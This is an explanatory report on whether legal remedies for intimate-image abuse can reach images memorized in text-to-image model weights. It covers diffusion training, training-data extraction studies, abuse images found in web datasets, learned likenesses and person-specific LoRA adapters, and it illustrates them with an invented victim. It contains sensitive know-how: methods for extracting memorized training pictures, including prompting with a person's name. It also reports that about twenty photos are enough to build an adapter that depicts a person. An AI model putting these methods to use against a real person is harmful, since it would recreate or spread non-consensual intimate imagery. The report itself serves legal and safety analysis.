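# Can legal remedies for intimate-image abuse reach content memorized in model weights?

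## Where a person's image can sit in an AI system

Intimate-image abuse is making, sharing or threatening to share a sexual or nude image of someone without their consent. The image can be a real photograph or computer-generated. The Law Commission's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022), a review of the criminal law of England and Wales, uses the term for taking and sharing intimate images without consent. It lists psychological harm, worsening physical health and financial loss among the consequences. It also recommends that threatening to share an intimate image be a crime even if the image does not exist.

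The law on intimate-image abuse developed around real pictures. In *Deepfakes, Real Enforcement Challenges*, Louk (2026) contrasts the "revenge porn" cases of the early 2010s, in which someone typically shared a genuine intimate picture, with deepfakes, which show a real person in scenes that never happened. As late as 2022, the Law Commission found that the existing English offences did not cover sharing a sexual deepfake, even when the sharer meant to cause distress.

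Newer definitions cover both authentic images and digitally altered or generated ones. *Intimate Image Abuse Research Reveals Rising Reports but Low Charge Rates*, by the British charity Refuge, includes digitally altered images. The Singapore Ministry of Law's *Intimate image abuse* expressly includes images made by "nudify" apps, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a nude. The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) uses the term "digital forgery" for a computer-made intimate picture that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic one. The definitions differ on whether making an image and keeping it private is abuse. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, count the making as abuse in itself, while Singapore's definition covers only communicating, offering or advertising the image online.

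Most targets of AI-made sexual images may now be people with no public profile. For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 41 days of posts from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users request such images, and identified 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos of real people. About 56% depicted non-celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. Part of the increase reflects a difference in sources, because MrDeepFakes, a site that featured heavily in the earlier studies, allowed only celebrity targets. The software that separated celebrities from non-celebrities was also correct on only 88 of 100 test images.

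### How a text-to-image model works

Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators associated with the company Stability AI, produced more than two-fifths of the still images in that collection. It is a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time.

The developer first needs a training set of captioned images, which it usually collects from web pages with software. The model card for Stable Diffusion (the description published alongside it) named a dataset called LAION-5B. That dataset consists of nearly six billion image URLs, according to *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a commentary by the law firm William Fry. A URL is only an address, so a developer has to download each image to train on it. If the website later deletes the image, the developer's copy remains.

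Training then repeats one exercise an enormous number of times:

1. The program takes a captioned picture and compresses it into a smaller grid of numbers.
2. It adds a known dose of random noise to the grid.
3. A neural network (layers of simple calculations, each feeding the next) receives the noisy grid and the caption, and predicts the noise that the program added.
4. The program measures the error and adjusts the network's weights very slightly, so that its next prediction is a little better.

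The weights are the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network influences the next. They start out random. The judge Joanna Smith briefly explained this in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), a case that the picture agency Getty Images brought in the English High Court over the use of its photographs.

Let x₀ be the compressed picture, ε the noise and t the noise level. The program forms the noisy version xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε, where aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise increases. Training searches for weights θ that minimize the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t, c)‖², the squared gap between the real noise and the network's prediction of it, given the caption c. The program randomly omits the caption in some training steps, so the network also learns to predict noise without text. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) describes this method and calls the result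 the unconditional prediction.

During training, each picture makes a long series of tiny changes to the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that all the other pictures in the training set also change. No step in training saves the picture as a file.

To generate an image, a user types a description, called the prompt. The program starts with a grid of pure noise. It uses the network to predict the noise in the grid given the prompt, removes part of that noise, and repeats these steps. It can also compare the predictions with and without the prompt and exaggerate the difference, so that the image matches the prompt more closely. A decoder then expands the finished grid into a full image. Modern models commonly work on a compressed grid in this way, according to *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026).

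### Training set, weights, system and output

A model does not use its training set to generate images, so a developer could delete every image it collected and the model would work exactly as before. It therefore matters whether a legal demand concerns the training set or the model, and everyday language tends to confuse the two.

The training set is a store of pictures and captions. The weights are a separate file of numbers that training produces. An AI system consists of the model, the website or app through which people use it, the account controls, and the filters that block certain prompts or results. The output is the picture the system generates, which becomes a published image once someone posts it.

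The Grok episode shows how easily these are confused. In late December 2025, users of the social network X prompted Grok, xAI's chatbot, to produce thousands of sexualized images of real people. Ding and colleagues examined five headlines from the following weeks and found that "Grok" referred to several things at once, including a chatbot and the family of models beneath it. On January 9, 2026, X limited the chatbot's image feature to paying subscribers, but journalists found that free users could still reach the same model, with the same weights, through the Grok website and mobile app.

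Who holds the weights matters as much. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own machines and can add safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model. With open weights, anyone can download, copy and modify the file. Rochman (2025), in *“Unwilling Avatars” revisited*, notes that a developer who has published weights can no longer limit access to them or see what people do with them. Louk similarly says that an open model cannot be shut off unless its maker built in a kill switch.

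### One person in four situations

In this invented example, Dervla Quist works in Cork. In 2019 a former partner posted a nude photograph of her on a forum, with her name in the caption. The forum deleted it two years later, but by then a developer had downloaded it along with a few billion other images.

Suppose first that the model trained on those images has memorized that photograph, meaning it can reproduce it almost exactly. Somebody who types her name or the old caption may get back something very close to the original, years after the forum took it down. If the developer kept its downloaded copy, that is an ordinary file which somebody can find and delete. But the developer also has the model's weights, which contain a pattern from which the model can produce the picture again. If the weights are open, everyone who downloaded them has that pattern too.

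The legal scholar James Grimmelmann and the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper say a model has memorized a specific piece of training data when it is possible to reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* (2026) quotes this definition from the 2025 version of their essay. Recovering training data from a model, through its outputs or directly from its weights, is called extraction, though Grimmelmann and Cooper use that word only when a user deliberately makes the model generate the copy.

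Cooper and Grimmelmann argued in the first version of *The Files Are in the Computer* (2024) that memorized data is in the model itself and does not merely appear when someone writes a clever prompt. Joanna Smith wrote in the High Court of Justice that "the model itself does not store training data". Much of the legal disagreement is about whether both statements can be true.

A model may be able to depict Quist even if the nude photograph was not in its training data. Local newspapers have put several hundred captioned pictures of her online, and a model trained on enough of these may come to associate her name with her face and build. It could then depict her in new pictures that copy none of the old ones. This ability, a learned likeness, can yield a nude of Quist even if nobody ever photographed her naked, because the model can combine her features with what it learned about bodies from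 pictures of other people. Until someone types a prompt, the likeness exists only as an ability spread through the weights, with no image of her to point to, and the same parties hold it as before. The line between a learned likeness and memorization is not sharp. Cooper and Grimmelmann call memorization a difference in degree, since every useful model learns something about its training data.

The third situation can arise without the original developer's help. A man from Quist's cycling club saves twenty photographs from her Instagram account and uses them to train a person-specific adapter for a general model with open weights. He leaves the model's weights frozen and trains a small set of extra ones, a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. When he loads the adapter file together with the general model, the pair produces pictures of her. Cui and colleagues report that as few as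 20 photographs are enough. The adapter is a separate file that is only about Quist. It sits on his computer and, if he shares it, on a hosting site and the computers of everyone who downloaded it. The company that made the general model has no copy and may never hear of it.

Last, a patient takes Quist's portrait from her clinic's staff page and uploads it to a nudify website. This is a supplied photo. The model behind the site may never have been trained on pictures of her. It takes her face from the portrait and generates the body from what it learned from other people's pictures. Ding and colleagues describe an early example, the 2019 app DeepNude, which could not generate images of men because its training set contained only women. The portrait is on the clinic's website and the patient's phone, and it passes through the servers of the nudify site's operator, who may keep it. The weights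 need not contain anything about her, before or after the upload.

If Quist found a fake nude of herself online, she would often be unable to tell which of the last three produced it. Ding and colleagues point out that operators of nudify sites say they use generative AI but do not specify the model.

### What a remedy can act on

A remedy can act on the training set, the weights, the system or the published output. Much of the law is instead aimed at the person responsible. Of the 63 US state laws that Ding and colleagues read, only five explicitly target technology actors. Four kinds of legal remedy do target the images or the technology.

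- **Removal orders** require someone to take down or delete specified images, as when the US Congress gave platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid request.
- **Tool bans** prohibit AI systems that make such images, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) includes one, with which companies had to comply by December 2, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*.
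- **Erasure rights**, chiefly Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), let a person demand that an organization delete personal data about them.
- **Model deletion orders** require a company to destroy a trained model because of how it obtained or used the training data.

Carrying out any of these on a model requires a technical method. A developer can retrain the model from scratch without the offending pictures. It can try machine unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never used certain data, or no longer produces certain content. Or it can add an output filter, which blocks prompts or results but leaves the weights unchanged.

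Quist needs to find out whether any of these remedies can reach what the weights retain of her, even though they contain no image file to delete. She also needs to know in which of her four situations reaching it would stop the pictures.

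## How often image models memorize and reproduce training pictures

Image generators can reproduce some of their training pictures almost exactly, but in published tests they do so for a very small share. In the best-known test, researchers recovered about one in 3,700 of the pictures they tried, all of which had many copies in the training set. A developer downloaded Dervla Quist's photograph from a forum before the forum deleted it. The odds that a model trained on it will reproduce it depend heavily on how far the photograph had spread by the time of the download.

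### Why minimizing the training loss can produce a copy

Training lowers the average squared error of the network's noise predictions. For a single picture x with caption c, this error is the loss L(x) = ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t, c)‖², where xₜ is the noisy picture. The loss has no term that rewards originality, so fitting one picture very closely lowers the loss on that picture just as well as learning what faces look like in general.

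A network that guesses the noise in a picture is also guessing the picture, because subtracting the guessed noise and rescaling gives an estimate of the original. The squared error of that estimate equals L(x) · (1 − aₜ)/aₜ, so as L(x), the loss on that picture, approaches zero, the estimate approaches the picture. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* extends this to the first step of generation, when the network has only a caption and a grid of random noise. If the average loss on a captioned picture is at most e at that noise level, the estimate is within a distance r of the picture with a probability of at least 1 − (e/r²) · (1 − aₜ)/aₜ, give or take a small error. Because aₜ is close to 0 at that point, the guarantee applies only when the loss is tiny.

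Guidance strengthens the effect. In this step, the program exaggerates the difference between its predictions with and without the prompt. At the start, the prediction without a prompt is close to μ, the average of all the training pictures. The program therefore moves the image toward μ + g(x − μ), where x is the prediction with the prompt and g is greater than 1. Both predictions at the next step start from the resulting image, so even the prediction without a prompt shifts toward the training picture. The proofs assume a network that makes the best possible predictions, which no real network does.

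Suppose that n training pictures carry the caption c. Given a noisy grid z, the estimate of the original picture that minimizes the loss is a weighted average of those n pictures, in which picture xᵢ has a weight proportional to exp(−‖z − √aₜ · xᵢ‖² / 2(1 − aₜ)). As the noise shrinks, the nearest picture takes almost all the weight. A network at the exact minimum could therefore produce only its training pictures. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Sule, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also notes this. If only one picture carries the caption, the average has a single term, so the prompt alone selects that picture at every noise level. A caption containing Quist's full name could be unique to one picture.

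Real networks stop well short of the minimum because they have too few weights to fit everything and because developers end training before reaching it. This is why the networks can make new pictures. Researchers have to measure how close a network gets to the minimum for a particular photograph.

### What counts as extraction

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, supplied a formal definition. (Later studies usually cite the paper under the name of Nicholas Carlini, another of its authors.) A training picture x is extractable from a model if some efficient procedure, which does not receive x as an input, can use the model to produce a picture x̂ with

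ℓ(x, x̂) = √(Σ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² / d) ≤ δ

The sum runs over all d pixel values, and the distance is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The team set δ at 0.15, which allows a typical pixel to differ by 15% of the full range. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG shifts it by about 0.02 on the same scale.

The procedure does not receive x, so reproducing a photo that the user supplied does not count as extraction. For example, someone who uploads Quist's portrait to a nudify site and gets her face back has not extracted anything from the weights.

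Under a second definition, a picture is "(k, ℓ, δ)-eidetic memorized" if it is extractable and at most k pictures in the training set lie within a distance δ of it. The value of k is 1 for a picture that the developer collected once and high for something like a product photo that thousands of shops reuse.

Both definitions are deliberately narrow. When Nasr and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it generated a clearly recognizable one, but the test does not count it as memorization because the four nearest training pictures were all more than 0.3 away. A model can therefore use a learned likeness to produce a nude of a real person even if every extraction test finds no memorization.

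### The 2023 test

Nasr and colleagues chose Stable Diffusion 1.4 because its training pictures were public, so they could check what came out against what went in. The model had 890 million weights for 160 million pictures, or fewer than six weights per picture. They proceeded as follows:

1. They converted every training picture into a list of 512 numbers that summarizes its content, and used these lists to find near-duplicates.
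2. They took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated pictures.
3. They generated 500 images from each caption, each from different random noise, for a total of 175 million.
4. They compared the 500 images with one another. To avoid false matches between, say, two pictures with gray backgrounds, they cut each image into 16 tiles and used the distance between the worst-matching tiles.
5. They flagged a caption if at least 10 of its 500 images were nearly identical. A model that invents pictures should give different results from different noise, so repetition suggests a copy.
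6. They compared the flagged images with the training pictures.

They found 94 pictures within the distance of 0.15, which is 0.027% of the pictures they tried, or about one in 3,700. Judging by eye, they counted 109 near-copies, or about one in 3,200.

Neither figure is the rate for the whole training set. The team chose the 350,000 most-duplicated pictures out of 160 million because it expected to find memorization there. But a more determined attacker might have recovered more of the 350,000.

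A recognizable person was the main subject of 58% of the extracted pictures, and most of the rest showed products or logos. The model reproduced one picture of Ann Graham Lotz, an American evangelist, when the researchers typed only her name, which was part of a longer original caption. The result was at a distance of 0.031 from the training picture. Quist's case is uncomfortably similar because the caption of the forum post also included her name. But Lotz's picture was her Wikipedia portrait, which had presumably reached many other sites.

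Nasr and colleagues also tested Imagen, a generator Google had not released. They then tried unusual pictures instead of duplicated ones, ranking each by its average distance from its 1,000 nearest neighbors.

| Model | Pictures tried | Recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 350,000 most duplicated | 94 | 0.027% |
| Imagen | 1,000 most duplicated | 23 | 2.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 10,000 most unusual | 0 | 0% |
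| Imagen | 500 most unusual | 3 | 0.6% |

Imagen appears to reproduce duplicated pictures about 85 times as often as Stable Diffusion, but this overstates the gap. Imagen was tested on the 1,000 most duplicated pictures in its training set, while Stable Diffusion was tested on the top 350,000, which are less heavily duplicated on average. Unusual pictures allow a fairer comparison, and Imagen reproduced more of those too. "Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" attributes the difference to Imagen's larger network, longer training and smaller training set.

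### Newer methods and newer models

Webster's *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023) reached similar results with several orders of magnitude less computation than generating 175 million images takes. He extracted pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0, Deep Image Floyd and the commercial service Midjourney v4. He also described "template verbatims", easily missed copies that repeat most of a training picture but vary one part. These persisted even in systems whose developers had removed duplicates from the training set.

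Both methods start from captions, so an attacker has to know or guess what to type. Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, used no captions. They took an arbitrary image, added a lot of noise, used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to remove it, and repeated the process on the result thousands of times. Most images kept changing, but sometimes the process got stuck on one scene. In one run of 10,000 cycles, it settled on a room with a yellow chair and stayed there for more than 2,000 cycles. A reverse image search led to web shops that paste different artworks onto the same room.

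Someone using this method could therefore find a memorized picture by chance, without knowing the name of the person in it. The attacker needs control over the noise, which anyone with open weights has but users of a website with a prompt box usually don't. The attacker also cannot choose which picture comes out. The pictures recovered were stock photographs, watermarks and other material repeated many times on the web, so the method is a poor way to look for a particular woman's photograph.

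How many pictures count as memorized depends on the definition of memorization. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, objected that earlier tests compared similarity scores with arbitrary thresholds, which left the number of false alarms unknown. They took 61 pictures that other researchers had confirmed as memorized by Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated images from the captions that trigger them. As a control, they did the same for 300 training pictures that the model had not memorized. Using the typical output for each picture, and keeping the expected share of false alarms below 5%, they certified 36 of the 61 as memorized. When they used the single closest output instead, the count rose to about 46.

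All 61 pictures were already known cases of memorization, so those figures don't measure how often the model memorizes pictures. Only 39 of the 1,826 generated images, or 2.1%, matched a training picture pixel for pixel, and they covered 5 of the 61 pictures. The model mostly kept the layout and changed the details. For an intimate photograph, it would matter a lot whether the face changed.

Majhi and Bagchi also found that memorized pictures persist when people build new models from old ones. Hobbyists made RealisticVision 5.1 by training Stable Diffusion 1.5 further. In the same audit, it reproduced 30 of the 61 pictures, including 29 of the 36 that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had reproduced. If a model with open weights has memorized Quist's photograph, many models built from it may retain the photograph too.

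Video generators can inherit pictures in the same way. *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined ModelScope, a video model built on Stable Diffusion. Prompts known to trigger memorized pictures in image models produced a copied frame in 15.4% of its videos. The study also tested 500 captions from the most-duplicated clips in a public video dataset on four video models. Between 3.8% and 20.2% of the resulting videos contained at least one frame that closely matched a training clip. These percentages are shares of outputs from prompts chosen to elicit copying, so they aren't comparable with the 0.027% for pictures. The models copied movements more often than frames, in 19% to 33% of the videos, which matters because a person's gait can identify them.

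The models in that study are now old. *From Gist to Verbatim* (2026) demonstrates memorization in a somewhat newer video model, CogVideoX-2b, by training it on a single clip until it reproduces that clip. The output first loosely resembles the original, then copies it. Because the experiment planted the clips on purpose, it doesn't show how often memorization happens in ordinary training.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 dates from 2022, but researchers were still using it for these audits in October 2026 because calculating a memorization rate requires knowing which pictures a model was trained on. For most current commercial generators, only the developer knows that. An outsider can still show that a closed model reproduces a picture known from the public web, as Webster did with Midjourney. Chen and colleagues met the same obstacle with LaVie, a video model trained partly on 25 million private clips,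 and could measure copying only from the public part of its training set. The rates found for Stable Diffusion therefore can't be assumed to apply to today's generators, whose rates could be higher or lower.

### When copying begins and what reduces it

Bonnaire and colleagues found in 2025, as Sharma and Martiniani explain, that a diffusion model begins to make good new pictures before it begins to reproduce its training pictures. The training time needed to make good new pictures hardly depends on the size of the training set, but the time before copying begins grows roughly in proportion to it. With twice as many pictures, a developer can train about twice as long before the model begins to copy.

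In small experiments, image models copy less when they are trained on more pictures. Majhi and Bagchi trained the same tiny network on different numbers of thumbnail photographs and generated 500 images from each version. With 100 training pictures, 483 of the 500 images were copies. With 500 training pictures, 103 were copies, with 1,000 there were 2, and with 2,000 or more there were none. When they trained a version with 1,000 pictures three times as long, the number of copies rose to 24.

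A developer could therefore stop in time, but the usual measure does not show when. Developers normally watch the loss on pictures kept out of training and stop when it rises. In Sule and colleagues' experiments with up to 4,096 photographs, that loss kept falling even as most of the models came to produce only copies. They propose watching the curvature of the loss instead, meaning how sharply it bends when the picture changes a little. The curvature for training pictures diverged from that for held-out pictures at about the time copying increased sharply, so a developer could use it to detect that a model has begun to memorize. But curvature did not predict how often the model would copy a particular picture, so Quist could not use it to find out whether her photograph is affected.

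Removing duplicates before training only partly prevents memorization. When Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates from a standard set of 50,000 thumbnails and retrained, the number of pictures they could extract fell from 1,280 to 986. They expected a stronger effect on web-scale training sets, where duplication is more extreme. They also tried differential privacy, which limits how much any one picture can change the weights and adds noise to hide the influence that remains. The technique provides a mathematical privacy guarantee, but their training runs failed every time.

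Other methods work while the model is generating. The simplest inserts random words or numbers into the prompt so that it no longer matches the memorized caption. In Majhi and Bagchi's audit, this cut the number of certified pictures from 36 to 11 or 10. A method that adjusts the numerical form of the prompt cut it to zero, meaning that the typical output was no longer a copy. By the older rule, which requires only one close match, that method still left 9 to 21 pictures.

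Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Memories*, report the best results. They found that memorized pictures often come out looking damaged because the program takes abnormally large steps while removing the noise. Their software compares each step with those from about 50 ordinary generations and shrinks it when it is too large. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it distinguished memorized from ordinary generations almost perfectly and reduced the rate of copying to 0.0%, adding a hundredth of a second per image. The result is impressive, but it covers only known triggers for one old model. The weights are also unchanged, so anyone who runs an open model without the extra software gets the copies back. Removing a picture from the weights after training is harder.

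### One leaked photograph and one that spread

Each extra copy of a picture in the training set adjusts the network toward that picture again, which is the main reason to expect duplicates to be at risk of being memorized. Most of the pictures that Nasr and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-copies, but they warn that this partly reflects their method, because they searched only among duplicates. Earlier work that Sharma and Martiniani cite attributed copying about as much to captions as to duplicates, and found it common in models that take text prompts and much rarer in models that do not.

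It is less clear what happens to pictures that appear only once. The three unusual pictures that Nasr and colleagues recovered from Imagen were all unique in its training set. That seems to fit an older idea from research on image classifiers that a network learns common things from general patterns but can only get rare things right by memorizing them.

Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*. They trained a model on 10,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, each with 40 labels such as "bald" or "wearing lipstick", and used the labels to estimate how common each combination of features was. At intervals during training, they generated 50,000 images and checked which training photographs appeared among them. The model reproduced faces with common features earlier in training than faces with rarer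 ones. They saw the same pattern in artificial strings of symbols with no duplicates, so repetition of whole examples cannot explain it. Their explanation is that the network learns common features from every picture that has them, and needs to learn little more to reproduce a picture composed entirely of such features.

The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Nasr and colleagues gave Imagen each unusual picture's own caption, and a rare caption can single out one picture, as the formula for the ideal estimate shows. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues looked at what turned up in a large sample, where no caption singled out a rare picture. The Imagen test also had no comparison group of ordinary unique pictures, so it can't show that the unusual ones were at greater risk. The later study is better designed to test which pictures are memorized first, but its models were small and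 far more prone to copying than a web-scale generator. By the end, 29% of the images were copies.

If Quist's former partner posted the photograph on one forum and nobody copied it, the chance that a large model can reproduce it is probably low, but it is hard to say how low. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000 unusual pictures, but even at the rate for duplicated pictures it would have reproduced only two or three, so zero proves little. Imagen can reproduce a picture that appeared only once in its training data. If models do memorize common-looking pictures first, being unremarkable does not protect an ordinary bedroom selfie. An attacker could also use her name, which is in the caption, as a prompt.

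If other sites had reposted the photograph hundreds of times, it would be the kind of picture researchers have extracted from models. Near-copies, such as cropped or watermarked versions, would add to the risk. The people whose intimate images spread furthest therefore face the greatest risk that a model memorizes those images, and they also have the most copies to pursue outside the model.

Someone who already has part of a picture may find it easier to recover the rest. Nasr and colleagues covered the left half of 100 thumbnails and had small models fill in each one 5,000 times. The best reconstructions were markedly closer to the original when the model had trained on that picture. A cropped or censored version of an intimate photograph would give an attacker a similar starting point, although this experiment tested only tiny pictures and small models.

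### Abusive and intimate images in training sets

A model can memorize an intimate picture only if the picture was in its training set, and there is good evidence that web-scale collections include illegal ones. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched LAION-5B, a dataset that Stable Diffusion's developers drew on, for images of child sexual abuse. He compared hashes, or digital fingerprints, of its pictures with databases of known abuse images and found many hundreds of matches. He used other software to find further candidates. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the sources of the images included mainstream social media and popular adult video sites. The researchers never looked at the pictures, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection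 confirmed matches where it could.

News reports gave different totals for child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) reported more than 1,000 identified images and noted that the researchers had checked only a subset of the files. paNOW's *'Slap in the face'* (2023) reported more than 3,200 suspected images. Both totals are tiny fractions of the dataset's more than five billion entries, and both are minimums because hash matching finds only pictures that somebody has already reported.

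Withdrawing LAION-5B's links does not delete the copies that developers already hold. Thiel told the news site 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had such images unless they had taken extraordinary measures.

A later audit found the same problem in NudeNet, a dataset of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train nudity detectors. 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images* reports that the Canadian Centre found more than 120 images of known victims in it, and that more than 250 academic works had used or cited the dataset. NudeNet is not used to train image generators, but the moderation specialists who compiled it also failed to notice what they had collected.

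There is less evidence about adults. Fortune (2023) reports that Google kept Imagen unreleased in 2022 after an audit of the LAION data used to train it found pornography, among other things. Software can't tell from the images how much of that pornography was published with the consent of the people in it. A detector can recognize nudity, but a picture posted in revenge may look exactly like one that its subject chose to post. Still, a dataset that included abuse images from adult video sites very probably also included adults' leaked pictures from the same sites.

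None of the extraction studies described above tested intimate images of adults. They recovered portraits, products, logos, stock scenes and video clips, so they don't measure how often generators reproduce leaked nudes. Such a study would be difficult to run lawfully. Confirming extraction requires comparing the output with the original, so researchers would first have to obtain pictures that the people in them never agreed to share. Each successful extraction would then create a new copy, which might itself be an offense where the law forbids making such an image without consent. Nasr and colleagues printed only pictures of public figures who had chosen to put them online. Majhi and Bagchi point out that a procedure for confirming what a model has memorized is also a step toward extracting it.

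Automated fingerprint matching would spare researchers from looking at the results, as it did at Stanford, but the model would still have to generate them. Researchers could more safely test ordinary portraits with similar captions and the same number of copies in the training data, and assume that the model reproduces nudes as often. They could also train a model on pictures that adults volunteer of themselves, though that would show only that copying can happen, not how often it does.

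## How models depict a person without a memorized picture

When a model hasn't memorized a photograph of a person, the face in a fake nude can still come from the general model's weights, from an adapter or from a photo that the user uploads. For private people, the evidence points mostly to the uploaded photo. In that case, deleting their data from the model would not have prevented the fake image.

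### How many captioned photos tie a name to a face

A text-to-image model learns a person's face the same way it learns what a bicycle looks like. Whenever a captioned picture of a politician comes up in training, the network predicts the noise added to the picture slightly better if it connects the name with the face. One picture usually makes little difference, but after enough of them, the model produces that face from the name alone.

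Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, tried to find out how many pictures are enough. Ideally, they would have trained the same model repeatedly with different numbers of pictures of one person, but they put the cost at about $10 million for a person with 100,000 pictures. Instead, they compared different people in models that already existed:

1. They chose 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, some with almost no pictures in the training set and some with tens of thousands.
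2. They searched the captions for each name and used face recognition to discard pictures that did not show the person. Across all their searches, which also covered artists' styles, only about 60% of the pictures showed what the caption mentioned.
3. They generated 1,000 images of each person.
4. They scored how closely the generated faces matched the faces in the training pictures.
5. They sorted the people by number of training pictures and used a statistical method to find the point where the scores jumped.

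| Model | Celebrities | Politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 pictures | 234 pictures |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 pictures | 369 pictures |

Fifteen volunteers rated generated faces of 40 celebrities, and their judgments matched the threshold in 82.5% of cases. The threshold therefore holds in most cases but may not hold for a particular person.

It also matters whether the person appears alone in the pictures. Politicians may need fewer pictures because they appear alone in theirs about twice as often. Cacee Cobb had 706 pictures in the training set but was alone in only six, and the model drew her poorly. The model drew the actress Thandiwe Newton well, even though only 172 pictures were under that name, because another 12,177 were captioned "Thandie Newton".

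These estimates are for old models and rest on comparisons between different people. The method also assumes that every picture of a person affects the model equally, which Cobb's case contradicts. Still, the estimates can be roughly applied to Dervla Quist. If a developer collected 400 of the newspaper pictures captioned with her name and 60% showed her, the model would have trained on 240 pictures of her, just above the lowest threshold and well below the others. Most private people have far fewer captioned pictures than that.

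### Measuring a learned likeness

Face-recognition software converts a picture of a face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. To compare two faces, researchers scale each list so that the squares of its entries add up to 1, then multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. A total of 1 means the lists are identical, and a total near 0 means the faces have little in common.

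Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *NAMESAKES*, used this to score how well a model knows a person. They generated k images from the person's name and averaged their similarity to a real photograph:

s = (1/k) · Σ eᵢ · e_real

Here eᵢ is the embedding of the i-th generated face and e_real is the embedding of the real one. They call a high score "identity memorization", although a model can score high without copying any particular picture.

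They tested four models on 1,269 public figures with English Wikipedia pages, from stars to little-known people. People with more page views tended to have higher scores, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.53. Scores also differed a lot between models. For the actress Casey Wilson, two versions of SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model, scored above 0.37, while two versions of Flux, a newer model from another company, scored below 0.07.

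Computing s requires a real photograph, which a worried person may not want to upload, so Alper and colleagues also built a test that needs only the name. It checks whether a model generates the same distinctive face each time it is given the name, because a model that hasn't learned whose face goes with a name generates a plausible face, often a different one each time. They tested this by pairing each real name with an invented one, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. For the more famous half of the names, the test distinguished real from invented well, scoring 0.84 to 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the most obscure tenth, it scored 0.41 to 0.56. Even those people have Wikipedia pages with photographs, so these models have probably learned a typical private person's face no better.

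Quist could try this herself by typing her name several times and checking whether her face keeps appearing. If it doesn't, that would be reassuring but not conclusive. Alper and colleagues advise against relying on their test alone for any one name, and two people may share a name.

It is also unclear how similar two faces must be to count as the same person. In *GenEAva*, Yu, Mallick and colleagues (2025) set the threshold at a face-recognition similarity score of 0.68. They trained SDXL further on 1,080 pictures of facial expressions and generated 13,230 faces. None reached the threshold when compared with the faces in those pictures or in a set of celebrity photographs. But when five people viewed 100 of the closest pairs, each thought that between one and five pairs showed the same person. Alper and colleagues used the same face-recognition network and treated an average score of 0.37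 as a fairly faithful likeness. A threshold of 0.68 could therefore miss faces that a victim's friends would recognize.

The software's scores also match human judgments less closely for some groups. In Alper and colleagues' tests, the correlation was 0.74 for white faces but only 0.36 for Asian faces. An audit that relied on these scores would be less trustworthy for victims in those groups.

### What an adapter adds to the weights

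A person-specific adapter supplies the likeness that the general model lacks. Most of a network's weights sit in large grids of numbers. Ordinary further training changes every number in a grid W, which has d rows and k columns. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper method for language models, which people later applied to image generators. It leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two thin grids:

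W + BA

B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is small. For an input x, the adapted layer computes Wx + BAx. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the original. Training then adjusts only A and B.

Suppose W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and r is 4. W then contains 1,000,000 numbers. B and A contain 4,000 each, or 8,000 together, which is 0.8% as many. If a model had 500 such grids, they would hold 500 million numbers and the adapter 4 million. At two bytes per number, the grids would take up 1 gigabyte and the adapter 8 megabytes, about the size of a few phone photos. The adapter is proportionally smaller for larger grids. Hu and colleagues cut the file for one version of the language model GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

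The adapter needs so few numbers because the general model can already draw faces, bodies and lighting. The adapter only has to supply what distinguishes one woman's face from faces in general.

The man from Quist's cycling club could also add BA to W permanently and save the result as a new full-size model. Her likeness would then be in an ordinary-looking set of weights, with no separate adapter file to find. Only his copy and any copies made from it would contain her likeness.

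### Who the shared adapters depict

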